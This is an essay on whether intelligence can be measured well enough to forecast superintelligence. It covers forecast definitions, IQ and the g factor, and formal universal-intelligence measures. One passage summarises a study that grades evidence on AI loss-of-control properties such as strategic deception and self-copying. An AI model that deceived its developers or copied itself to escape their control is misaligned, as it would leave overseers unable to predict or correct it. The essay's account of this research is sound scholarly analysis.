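# Can Intelligence Be Measured Well Enough to Forecast Superintelligence?

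## What superintelligence forecasts claim, and what a scientific claim needs

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, but several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say they aim to build one, and some researchers and executives expect one within a few years. Anyone who makes such a forecast assumes that intelligence is measurable, that humans and machines fit on the same scale, and that past progress on that scale helps predict future progress.

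The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are much worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation.

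Later definitions are mostly as broad as Bostrom's but set a different performance threshold. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), a Microsoft AI announcement, defines superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. It limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, and people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence first and then hand it the problem. A machine could satisfy Bostrom's definition and fall well short of this one. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead and lists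 its properties, which include being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

### Four claims inside one forecast

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what many people who work on AI now believe. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will dramatically speed up progress and quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. They also expect those systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. Williams calls this the "superintelligence perspective" and points out that each part of it combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about speed and scale. If we separate these views, a typical forecast contains four claims, which need different evidence.

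The easiest claim to establish is that machines can exceed humans at many tasks, because a fair contest settles the matter for each task without a theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in a single domain. Williams adds that an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025, and that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

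The claim that machines will exceed humans at nearly all tasks needs a stated range of tasks and a fair sample from it, which may have to be large. A longer list of machine wins is not enough, because people choose which tasks to test and often choose ones whose answers are easy to check. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tests in which people do a piece of practical work, and reports that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. Machines may perform more or less evenly across tasks than people do, and only testing can show which.

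A forecast that gives a date also needs a rate of progress, a reason to expect that rate to hold, and a definition of arrival. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or national security. The report covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human level across most kinds of work. The researchers note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

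The forecast that superintelligence will arrive rapidly through self-improvement is a claim about cause and effect. AI has to speed up AI research, and each gain has to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down. Genewein and colleagues expect both effects to operate at once, and warn that the difference between their rates is hard to measure reliably in the early stages, when forecasters most want to know it.

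One of these claims can be true while another is false. AI could overtake people at nearly everything through sixty years of steady work, with no feedback loop. Or a feedback loop could run fast within software research but leave most other fields largely unchanged.

Williams's position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", depends on keeping them separate. He accepts that machines could in principle reproduce any human ability, and he neither dismisses current systems as fancy auto-complete nor predicts that progress is about to stop. His doubt starts from prior probability, meaning how likely a claim is before anyone looks at the specific evidence. The claim that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years starts out very low. He also takes seriously the evidence on the other side, including the steady growth in the length of software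 tasks that AI can complete and the record of some past forecasts. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning that Olympiad gold by 2025.

He knows of no argument that refutes the superintelligence perspective outright, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that it might be right. In his view, the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale: self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denying that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI at all. The progress so far is good evidence that Williams is right about the direction of AI, but it does not refute Newport, because AI could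 improve towards superintelligence and level off before reaching it. A forecaster needs a scale to say how far away superintelligence is and how fast AI is approaching it.

### Measuring what nobody can see

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as mathematical ability or intelligence, that people cannot observe directly but infer from test performance.

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Classical test theory, which Peh and colleagues summarise, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E:

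X = T + E

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Variance measures how widely scores spread. If a group's scores have a variance of 100, and 80 of that reflects real differences between the people, the reliability is 0.8. Adding comparable questions averages out some of the error. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so doubling the length of a test raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75.

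A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended attribute. Peh and colleagues describe two main threats to it, which they take from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test can leave out part of the attribute, as a mathematics exam does if it contains only arithmetic. Scores can also depend on something else, as when long, wordy questions turn the exam into a test of reading. An AI system whose training data included the exam questions has the same advantage as a pupil who saw them beforehand.

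Validity applies to an interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. Peh and colleagues describe the usual chain of inference, which runs from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real world, and finally to a decision. Each step needs its own evidence, but people who make claims about AI often skip several. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object in *Measurement to Meaning* that claims of general reasoning ability rest on narrow tests such as graduate-level exam questions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation.

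Even a valid score may contain less information than it appears to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers mean. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his types with familiar examples.

An ordinal scale gives the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond) by which scratches which. *Hard Headedness* (2014) compares Mohs ranks with Shore units, another measure of hardness. The one-rank step from talc to gypsum covers 1 Shore unit, while the one-rank step from corundum to diamond covers 1,100.

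An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first object is only about a tenth hotter. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

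Test scores do not rank high in this scheme. In the table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, Stevens listed raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, with a question mark beside the latter. Standard scores, which include IQ, give a person's distance from the average.

The claim that AI is improving requires only a scale that ranks systems in order. The claim that it is improving faster than before requires a scale with equal steps, and the claim that a system is "ten times as intelligent as a human" also requires a true zero. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described current systems as nearer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20%. This is clear as a figure of speech, but as a measurement it would need equal steps and an agreed starting point, and no accepted scale of research ability has them. Better instruments may change that. According to the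 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, later methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, put hardness on a ratio scale. Whether the same will happen for intelligence is an open question.

### Five tests for a claim

The standards for a claim about superintelligence are the ordinary ones. Five matter most:

1. A stated operational definition, which tells a stranger what to observe in order to decide whether the event has happened. Genewein and colleagues come close with their ten-year contest against experts, though nobody will ever stage it.
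2. A measure with known error. A gain of three points means little if the same system's score moves by five from one run to the next.
3. Independent replication, by people who did not make the claim and preferably have no stake in it. The Riemann proof has passed this test. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic replication of two influential models that forecast AI from trends in computing power.
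4. Success on data not used to build the claim. A curve with enough adjustable parts will fit any past, so the useful check is on what came afterwards. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of AGI have no resolved forecasts, meaning ones with a known outcome, on which to check their methods.
5. An outcome that would count against it. The superforecasters' 2.3% had one, and it happened. "Superintelligence will come eventually" has none, because no date can prove it wrong.

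Checking on fresh data matters most when a forecaster extrapolates, applying a measured relation outside the range of the data. Bostrom's 1998 paper contains a clear example. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and processor speed was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Bostrom extrapolated from these measurements to two estimates of the brain's processing power. The lower estimate, 100 trillion operations a second, was about six doublings away, which gave a date between 2004 and 2008. The higher, a thousand times greater, was about sixteen doublings away, which gave 2015 or 2024.

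Bostrom also wrote that the doubling trend, known as Moore's law, probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012. By that standard, the trend was a fair guide for the earlier dates but not the later ones. He said processor speed might well go on doubling after 2012, but the law could not be used to argue that it would. Every figure in the series also measures operations per second, not intelligence, so Bostrom dealt with software separately, using arguments about neuroscience and learning. An extrapolation may well turn out to be right, but it needs justification beyond the measurements it is based on.

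### Grading evidence without a verdict of true or false

Few claims about advanced AI will pass all five tests, so it helps to grade how strong the partial evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for the risk that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. It evaluates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to that risk, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. The evaluation uses questions adapted from Salaudeen and colleagues: does the study measure the property it names, does it cover the whole property, and do the results carry over to real use? Three of the paper's authors separately rated each study on each question as reasonable, proceed with caution, or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote.

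Fixed rules turned the marks into a judgment. If a study has even one "insufficient" mark, its evidence is speculative. If most of its marks are "caution", the claim is weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result. If most are "reasonable", the claim is highly plausible or highly implausible. Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, one weakly implausible and one speculative. No study scored high on whether its results carry over to real use. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

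The method has limitations, which the paper acknowledges. A striking result from an artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing. The verdict on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, changes from highly implausible under strict marking to weakly plausible under generous marking. No one can validate the rules, because there is no independent standard to check them against. But readers who disagree can see which mark to dispute, which they can't do with most arguments about AI.

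A more serious objection is that strictness of this kind can be imprudent, because ordinary proof of a catastrophe may come only when it happens. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Uuk and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific consensus does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

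All of this is sound advice about how to act, but it doesn't make any claim better supported. The right response depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, so even a weakly supported claim about an irreversible disaster can justify costly preparation. Two people can also accept the same forecast and act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation in different ways. Precaution also depends on grading the evidence honestly because, as Uuk and colleagues say, a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Based on the weak grades they gave, they recommend steady spending on better tests, along with incident reporting and independent outside assessors.

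## Intelligence tests in humans: what they measure and how well

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century, and their tests are the oldest and best-studied attempt to measure intelligence. The usual score is an intelligence quotient, or IQ.

### From answers to an IQ

An IQ test consists of questions and small tasks, which psychologists call items, such as defining words, repeating digits backwards or completing a visual pattern. The points a person earns make up the raw score, which means little alone because it depends on how hard the items are. The publisher therefore gives the test beforehand to a reference group, a sample that represents the population at each age. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (2008), a widely used test, this group was 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90.

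An IQ is the distance between a person's score and the average of the reference group:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − M) ÷ SD

Here X is the raw score, M is the average for people of the same age, and SD is the standard deviation of their scores, the usual measure of spread. Suppose someone scores 52 out of 70 on a test where people their age average 42, with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 standard deviations above average, which gives an IQ of about 119.

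IQ's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The bell curve is largely a convention too, because publishers usually rank raw scores and then assign IQs that fit a normal distribution. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

Good tests are very reliable. The Wechsler manual gives a reliability of 0.98 for consistency across items and 0.96 for people who took the test again some weeks later. At a reliability of 0.95, which is a little more cautious, the standard error of a score is

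15 × √(1 − 0.95) = 3.35 points

and 95% of errors fall within 1.96 times that, or 6.6 points either way. The person with an IQ of 119 therefore has an error band from about 112 to 126. A comparison between two people contains the errors of both, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be chance. A short quiz with a reliability of 0.8 would have a band of 13 points either way.

### Spearman's common factor

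An IQ score combines results from very different tasks, which makes sense only if the tasks have something in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman looked for this common element in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely 123 people could distinguish tones, weights and shades, and compared the results with other signs of ability. For children at a village school near his house, these signs included their teacher's ranking and a ranking for common sense, which he got by asking the oldest child about her schoolmates.

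His most useful data came from a preparatory school where 33 boys took part, 22 of whom had music lessons. Spearman ranked the boys in each subject and calculated correlations between the rankings. A correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Four of his subjects are enough to show the method:

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
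| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Spearman's explanation was that all the subjects draw on one common factor, now known as the g factor. If g is the only thing that two subjects share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings, meaning their own correlations with g. For classics, English and mathematics this gives three equations with three unknowns:

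c × e = 0.78, c × m = 0.70, e × m = 0.64

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.853, so the loading of classics is 0.92. The loadings of English and mathematics are then 0.84 and 0.76. The correlation of 0.63 between classics and music gives music a loading of 0.68.

These steps use four of the six correlations, so the other two can test the idea. The model predicts 0.58 for English and music and 0.52 for mathematics and music. Spearman observed 0.51 for both. The errors are well within what chance would produce in a group of 22 boys. But a test on so few boys could not have ruled out a moderately different model.

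Spearman also worked out how to correct a correlation for measurement error, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the village school, this raised a correlation of 0.38 between intelligence and sensory discrimination to slightly more than 1, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged the result with other estimates and concluded that the two abilities correspond completely. A more cautious interpretation is that large corrections to small samples can overshoot.

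The positive correlations have held up very well. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that mental abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's g at the top, and that the more specific abilities beneath it further improve predictions.

### Stability over a lifetime

If IQ tests measure something lasting, people should keep roughly the same rank among their peers as they age. Scotland provides an unusually good check. *Cohort Profile Update* (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018) describes how, on a single day in 1932, Scottish schools gave an intelligence test called the Moray House Test to 87,498 children, almost every pupil born in 1921. In 1947 the schools gave it to 70,805 children born in 1936. Decades later the psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues found some of these people, mostly around Edinburgh, and gave them the same test again.

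*Intelligence endures*, a figure in a Macmillan textbook, shows a correlation of 0.66 between scores at 11 and scores at about 80. *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years* reports a correlation of 0.54 for the 106 people tested at 90, which rises to 0.67 after a correction for range restriction. Range restriction occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another than the whole population does, which makes a correlation look weaker. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age* describes another Scottish group, in which an individually administered IQ test at 11 correlated 0.72 with a reading test at 77.

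For a psychological measure, these scores are remarkably stable over seven decades. People's rankings can still change, since a correlation of 0.66 means that childhood scores account for about 44% (0.66 squared) of the variance in later ones.

The correlations also reflect how people rank, not how high they score. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* reports that the average raw score in the group born in 1936 was 49.3 at age 11 and 64.6 at age 70. In the group born in 1921, people who took the test at both 79 and 90 declined by an average of almost one standard deviation. An age-adjusted IQ doesn't show these changes because it compares each person only with others of the same age.

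### What the scores predict

Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to identify French children who needed extra help at school. Tests still predict school results well. In *Intelligence and School Grades*, Roth, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples with more than 105,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and grades, after correcting for measurement error and range restriction.

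The evidence about jobs is weaker than psychologists believed for decades. The standard figure was a correlation of 0.51 between cognitive ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, retraced how it came about. The studies behind it, which the US Employment Service ran over many years, found an average correlation of only 0.28. Hunter then made two corrections:

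1. Supervisors' ratings, the measure of job performance, are unreliable. With an assumed reliability of 0.60, the correlation rises to 0.28 ÷ √0.60 = 0.36.
2. Employees differ less in ability than job applicants do, because employers have already turned some applicants away. Hunter's correction for this range restriction added another 42%, which gave 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues accept the correction for unreliable ratings but reject the one for range restriction, because employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. Hiring on some other basis, such as an interview, narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores correlate. If the correlation is 0.50 or less, the spread usually shrinks by less than 10%. A correction as large as Hunter's would require a correlation of at least 0.80, which the researchers find implausible. They also included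 jobs of every level of complexity and added newer American and European studies. Their revised estimate is 0.31. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, is higher, at 0.42.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covered only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

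If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.51 means that 67% of people who score in the top half on the test are also in the top half for job performance. The share is 60% for a correlation of 0.31, 57% for 0.22, and 50% for no correlation.

Some specialists think the revision went too far. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that it does not account for range restriction or job complexity. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* questions supervisors' ratings of job performance. In a large US Army project, mental ability correlated 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency but only 0.15 with a factor that reflected ratings by supervisors and peers. If supervisors judge performance poorly, their errors partly explain a test's low correlation with their ratings. The dispute was still going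 on in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues argued in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* for the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

The Army result is a good reason not to treat 0.22 or 0.31 as the upper limit of what ability contributes to work. But the old figure of 0.51 depended on a correction that the data did not justify. In 1989, a US National Academy of Sciences review of the same test programme declined to apply that correction, yet Schmidt and Hunter kept it in their 1998 review. Both sides accept that the tests predict something useful.

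### Schooling and the rise across generations

Education raises a person's IQ, so IQ is not fixed. People who stay in school longer have higher scores, but that could be because children with higher scores choose to stay. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies designed to get around this problem. The estimated gain for each extra year of education was about 1.2 IQ points in studies that took account of an earlier test score, 2.1 in studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer, and 5.2 in studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

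All three designs show a positive effect of schooling on scores, so the effect is hard to doubt. It is less clear whether schooling raises general ability or only some of the skills that the tests use.

Scores have also risen from one generation to the next, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn. The Scottish follow-up groups took the same test at age 11, and the group born in 1936 scored 2.7 raw points higher than the group born in 1921, equivalent to three to four IQ points. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, analysed data on almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013.

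Publishers respond by testing a new reference group every so often and resetting the average to 100, so an IQ of 100 today represents a different performance than it did in 1950. At a rise of 2.8 points a decade, an average person of a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the population was intellectually disabled, so at least part of the rise must reflect things such as familiarity with abstract puzzles. A 28-point gap between two generations can therefore mean something different from the same gap between two people of one generation.

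### Why the g factor appears

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, finds a common factor in a table of correlations but does not identify its cause. Spearman thought one underlying ability or resource contributes to every mental task. If he was right, people differ in how much of it they have, and g is an estimate of that amount.

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed from 1916 onwards that many small causes could produce the same table of correlations. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the argument. If the mind contains many independent elements, which Thomson called "bonds", and each test draws on a random share of them, two tests will correlate because they use some of the same bonds. If one test uses 81% of the bonds and another uses 64%, the expected correlation is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Spearman's model gives the same result for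 two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8.

Tredoux sides with Spearman. He argues that a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into small parts and renamed them. He also objects that doing a complex task takes organisation, which a random collection of bonds does not explain. These are reasonable criticisms of Thomson's model as an account of how the mind works, but they don't show that g is a single cause, because the sum of many separate parts can behave statistically like one thing.

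*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) proposes a more specific version of the overlap, in which most mental tests require some of the same executive processes, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention, along with skills specific to words, numbers or shapes. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the steps in a problem will fail it even with an excellent vocabulary or sense of space. This would also explain why tests tend to correlate more strongly among people with lower scores, since a weak executive process lowers scores on many tests at once. In this theory, g summarises performance across tests, as a price index summarises many prices, and nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

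Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, dispense with shared elements altogether. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow: a child who reads better learns more mathematics, and reasoning helps with both. A simple case with two abilities shows how this works. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that a person would reach in each ability separately, and suppose that these are unrelated across people and vary equally. If each ability also gains m times the level of the other, they settle at

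x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

and the correlation between them is 2m ÷ (1 + m²). With m at only 0.2, the correlation is 0.38. A common factor has appeared although the two abilities had nothing in common at the start.

All these models can reproduce the positive correlations, so other evidence is needed to choose between them. Studies of how abilities change during childhood, or of whether training one ability improves another, might provide it. Psychologists have not yet agreed on a model. The g factor is therefore well established as a statistical pattern among people, but it is still a hypothesis that g is a single thing a mind can have more or less of.

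### Is intelligence a quantity?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell made a more basic objection in 1997. Length and mass are quantities, unlike nationality, because their amounts have an order and add up. A long length, for example, consists of shorter ones. Michell argued that whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific question, separate from the task of building a test that assigns numbers to it. He said psychologists had built their tests without ever answering that question.

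It may be possible to test whether intelligence has additive structure. We can't combine two people's intelligence directly, as we can combine the lengths of two rods by laying them end to end. But in 1964 the mathematicians Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for additive structure indirectly, by checking whether the order of results across many combinations (of people and test items, for example) follows certain patterns. Few psychologists have applied such checks to intelligence.

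Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, applies Michell's argument to the AI industry. For example, he cites OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who said that a model's intelligence roughly equals "the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared successive models to a preschooler, a primary school pupil and a clever high school student. Brock replies that school grades mark a sequence of changes in human children, and that nobody has shown that the grades are distances along a single scale.

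Brock also doesn't think money can supply the missing unit. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is a quantity, but it depends on demand. Brock points out that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of the work.

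The title of Brock's essay overstates its argument. He shows that the assumption of quantity is unproven, as Michell also claims, but the assumption may still be true.

Psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, can reply that they do not need the assumption for most purposes. A university that wants the ablest applicants needs only to rank them and to have some evidence that the ranking predicts results. Spearman himself calculated his correlations from ranks. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends ordinary talk of intelligence in a similar way, by treating concepts as bundles of useful correlations. In its example, the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother, even though strength has no exact essence.

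This reply works for comparisons between systems, but claims about rates, such as Altman's, still need a scale with equal steps. Suppose the best AI systems of three successive years score 100, 110 and 120. If only the order means anything, scores of 100, 101 and 120 would be equally correct, and what looked like steady progress would instead look like a year of near-stagnation followed by a large jump.

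### What "IQ 200" would mean

People sometimes describe a superintelligence as a machine with an IQ of 200, or of several thousand. The modern IQ scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about one person in 76 billion is that far above the mean, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

Many stories about people with an IQ of 200 rely on an older formula, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. Such children are exceptional, but far more common than one in 76 billion. The formula also fails for adults, because a thirty-year-old who performed like an average sixty-year-old would score 200 without being exceptionally intelligent.

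No reference group can calibrate a score of 200 on the modern IQ scale, because calibration requires people who perform at that level. The best person in a sample of 2,200 should score about 150. The Scottish survey of 1932 tested almost every child in Scotland born in a single year, and its top child would score about 164. Even if psychologists tested everyone on Earth, the highest score would be around 195. Any higher score is an extrapolation from the bell curve that test publishers imposed on the scores.

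A machine that outperformed every living person could therefore receive a score of "above 195", and so could another machine vastly more capable than the first. The test's items set an even lower limit. In the example of the 70-point test, a perfect score gives an IQ of about 153, however easy the test was. Adding much harder items would not solve the problem, because items that nobody in the reference group can answer provide no human standard for comparison. Easy items also help little. In a standard model of test items that Peh and colleagues describe, an item that someone has a 99% chance of answering correctly provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about that person's ability as an equally good item that they have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

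The mix of tasks in an IQ test also reflects how abilities correlate in people. People who can repeat a long string of digits backwards tend to reason well, so the task is worth including. Any computer can reverse a million digits, but that is no evidence that it can reason. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways, and that no single linear quantity can capture general intelligence without arbitrary choices. Researchers have also found a common factor in the scores of AI systems, but it describes how those systems differ from one another, not how they compare with people. The correlations between IQ and school grades or job performance also come entirely from humans, so they give no reason to expect that a machine with the same raw score as a person with an IQ of 130 will do that person's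 job equally well.

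## Formal definitions of intelligence that apply to any agent

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it cannot place a system whose performance lies far outside the human range. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the distribution of machine performance keeps changing as technology advances.

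Animals raise similar difficulties. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a visual test may underrate them. It is also unclear what an animal's score should predict. If success meant having the most offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. Researchers also can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter adopted this method for machines because a general test can't assume that a machine understands language.

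### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In their example, someone tosses two coins each round and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

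The formal definition adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
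- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment whose program is 10 bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

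The weights are necessary because E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. People use the same principle when an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 and they give the expected answer, 10. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58.

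The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter could not say where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

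### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A reference machine works much like a programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a very short program, so chess gets a large weight.

Suppose there are only two environments. "Repeat" rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and "Alternate" rewards it for switching. On machine 1, the shortest program for Repeat is 2 bits long and the shortest for Alternate is 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On machine 2, the lengths are swapped.

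| | Reward in Repeat | Reward in Alternate | Υ on machine 1 | Υ on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

On machine 1, agent A's intelligence score is 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 16 = 0.24, almost twice agent B's. On machine 2, B's score is twice A's, although neither agent has changed.

Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, so mathematicians usually regard the choice of machine as harmless. A change of 100 bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so the same change can alter a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

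Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be very large. One of their examples is an environment in which an agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or none at all. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. Making every other environment's program only about 10 bits longer is enough to cut the weight of those environments a thousandfold.

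Leike and Hutter used constructions of this kind to prove that AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can score close to zero. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

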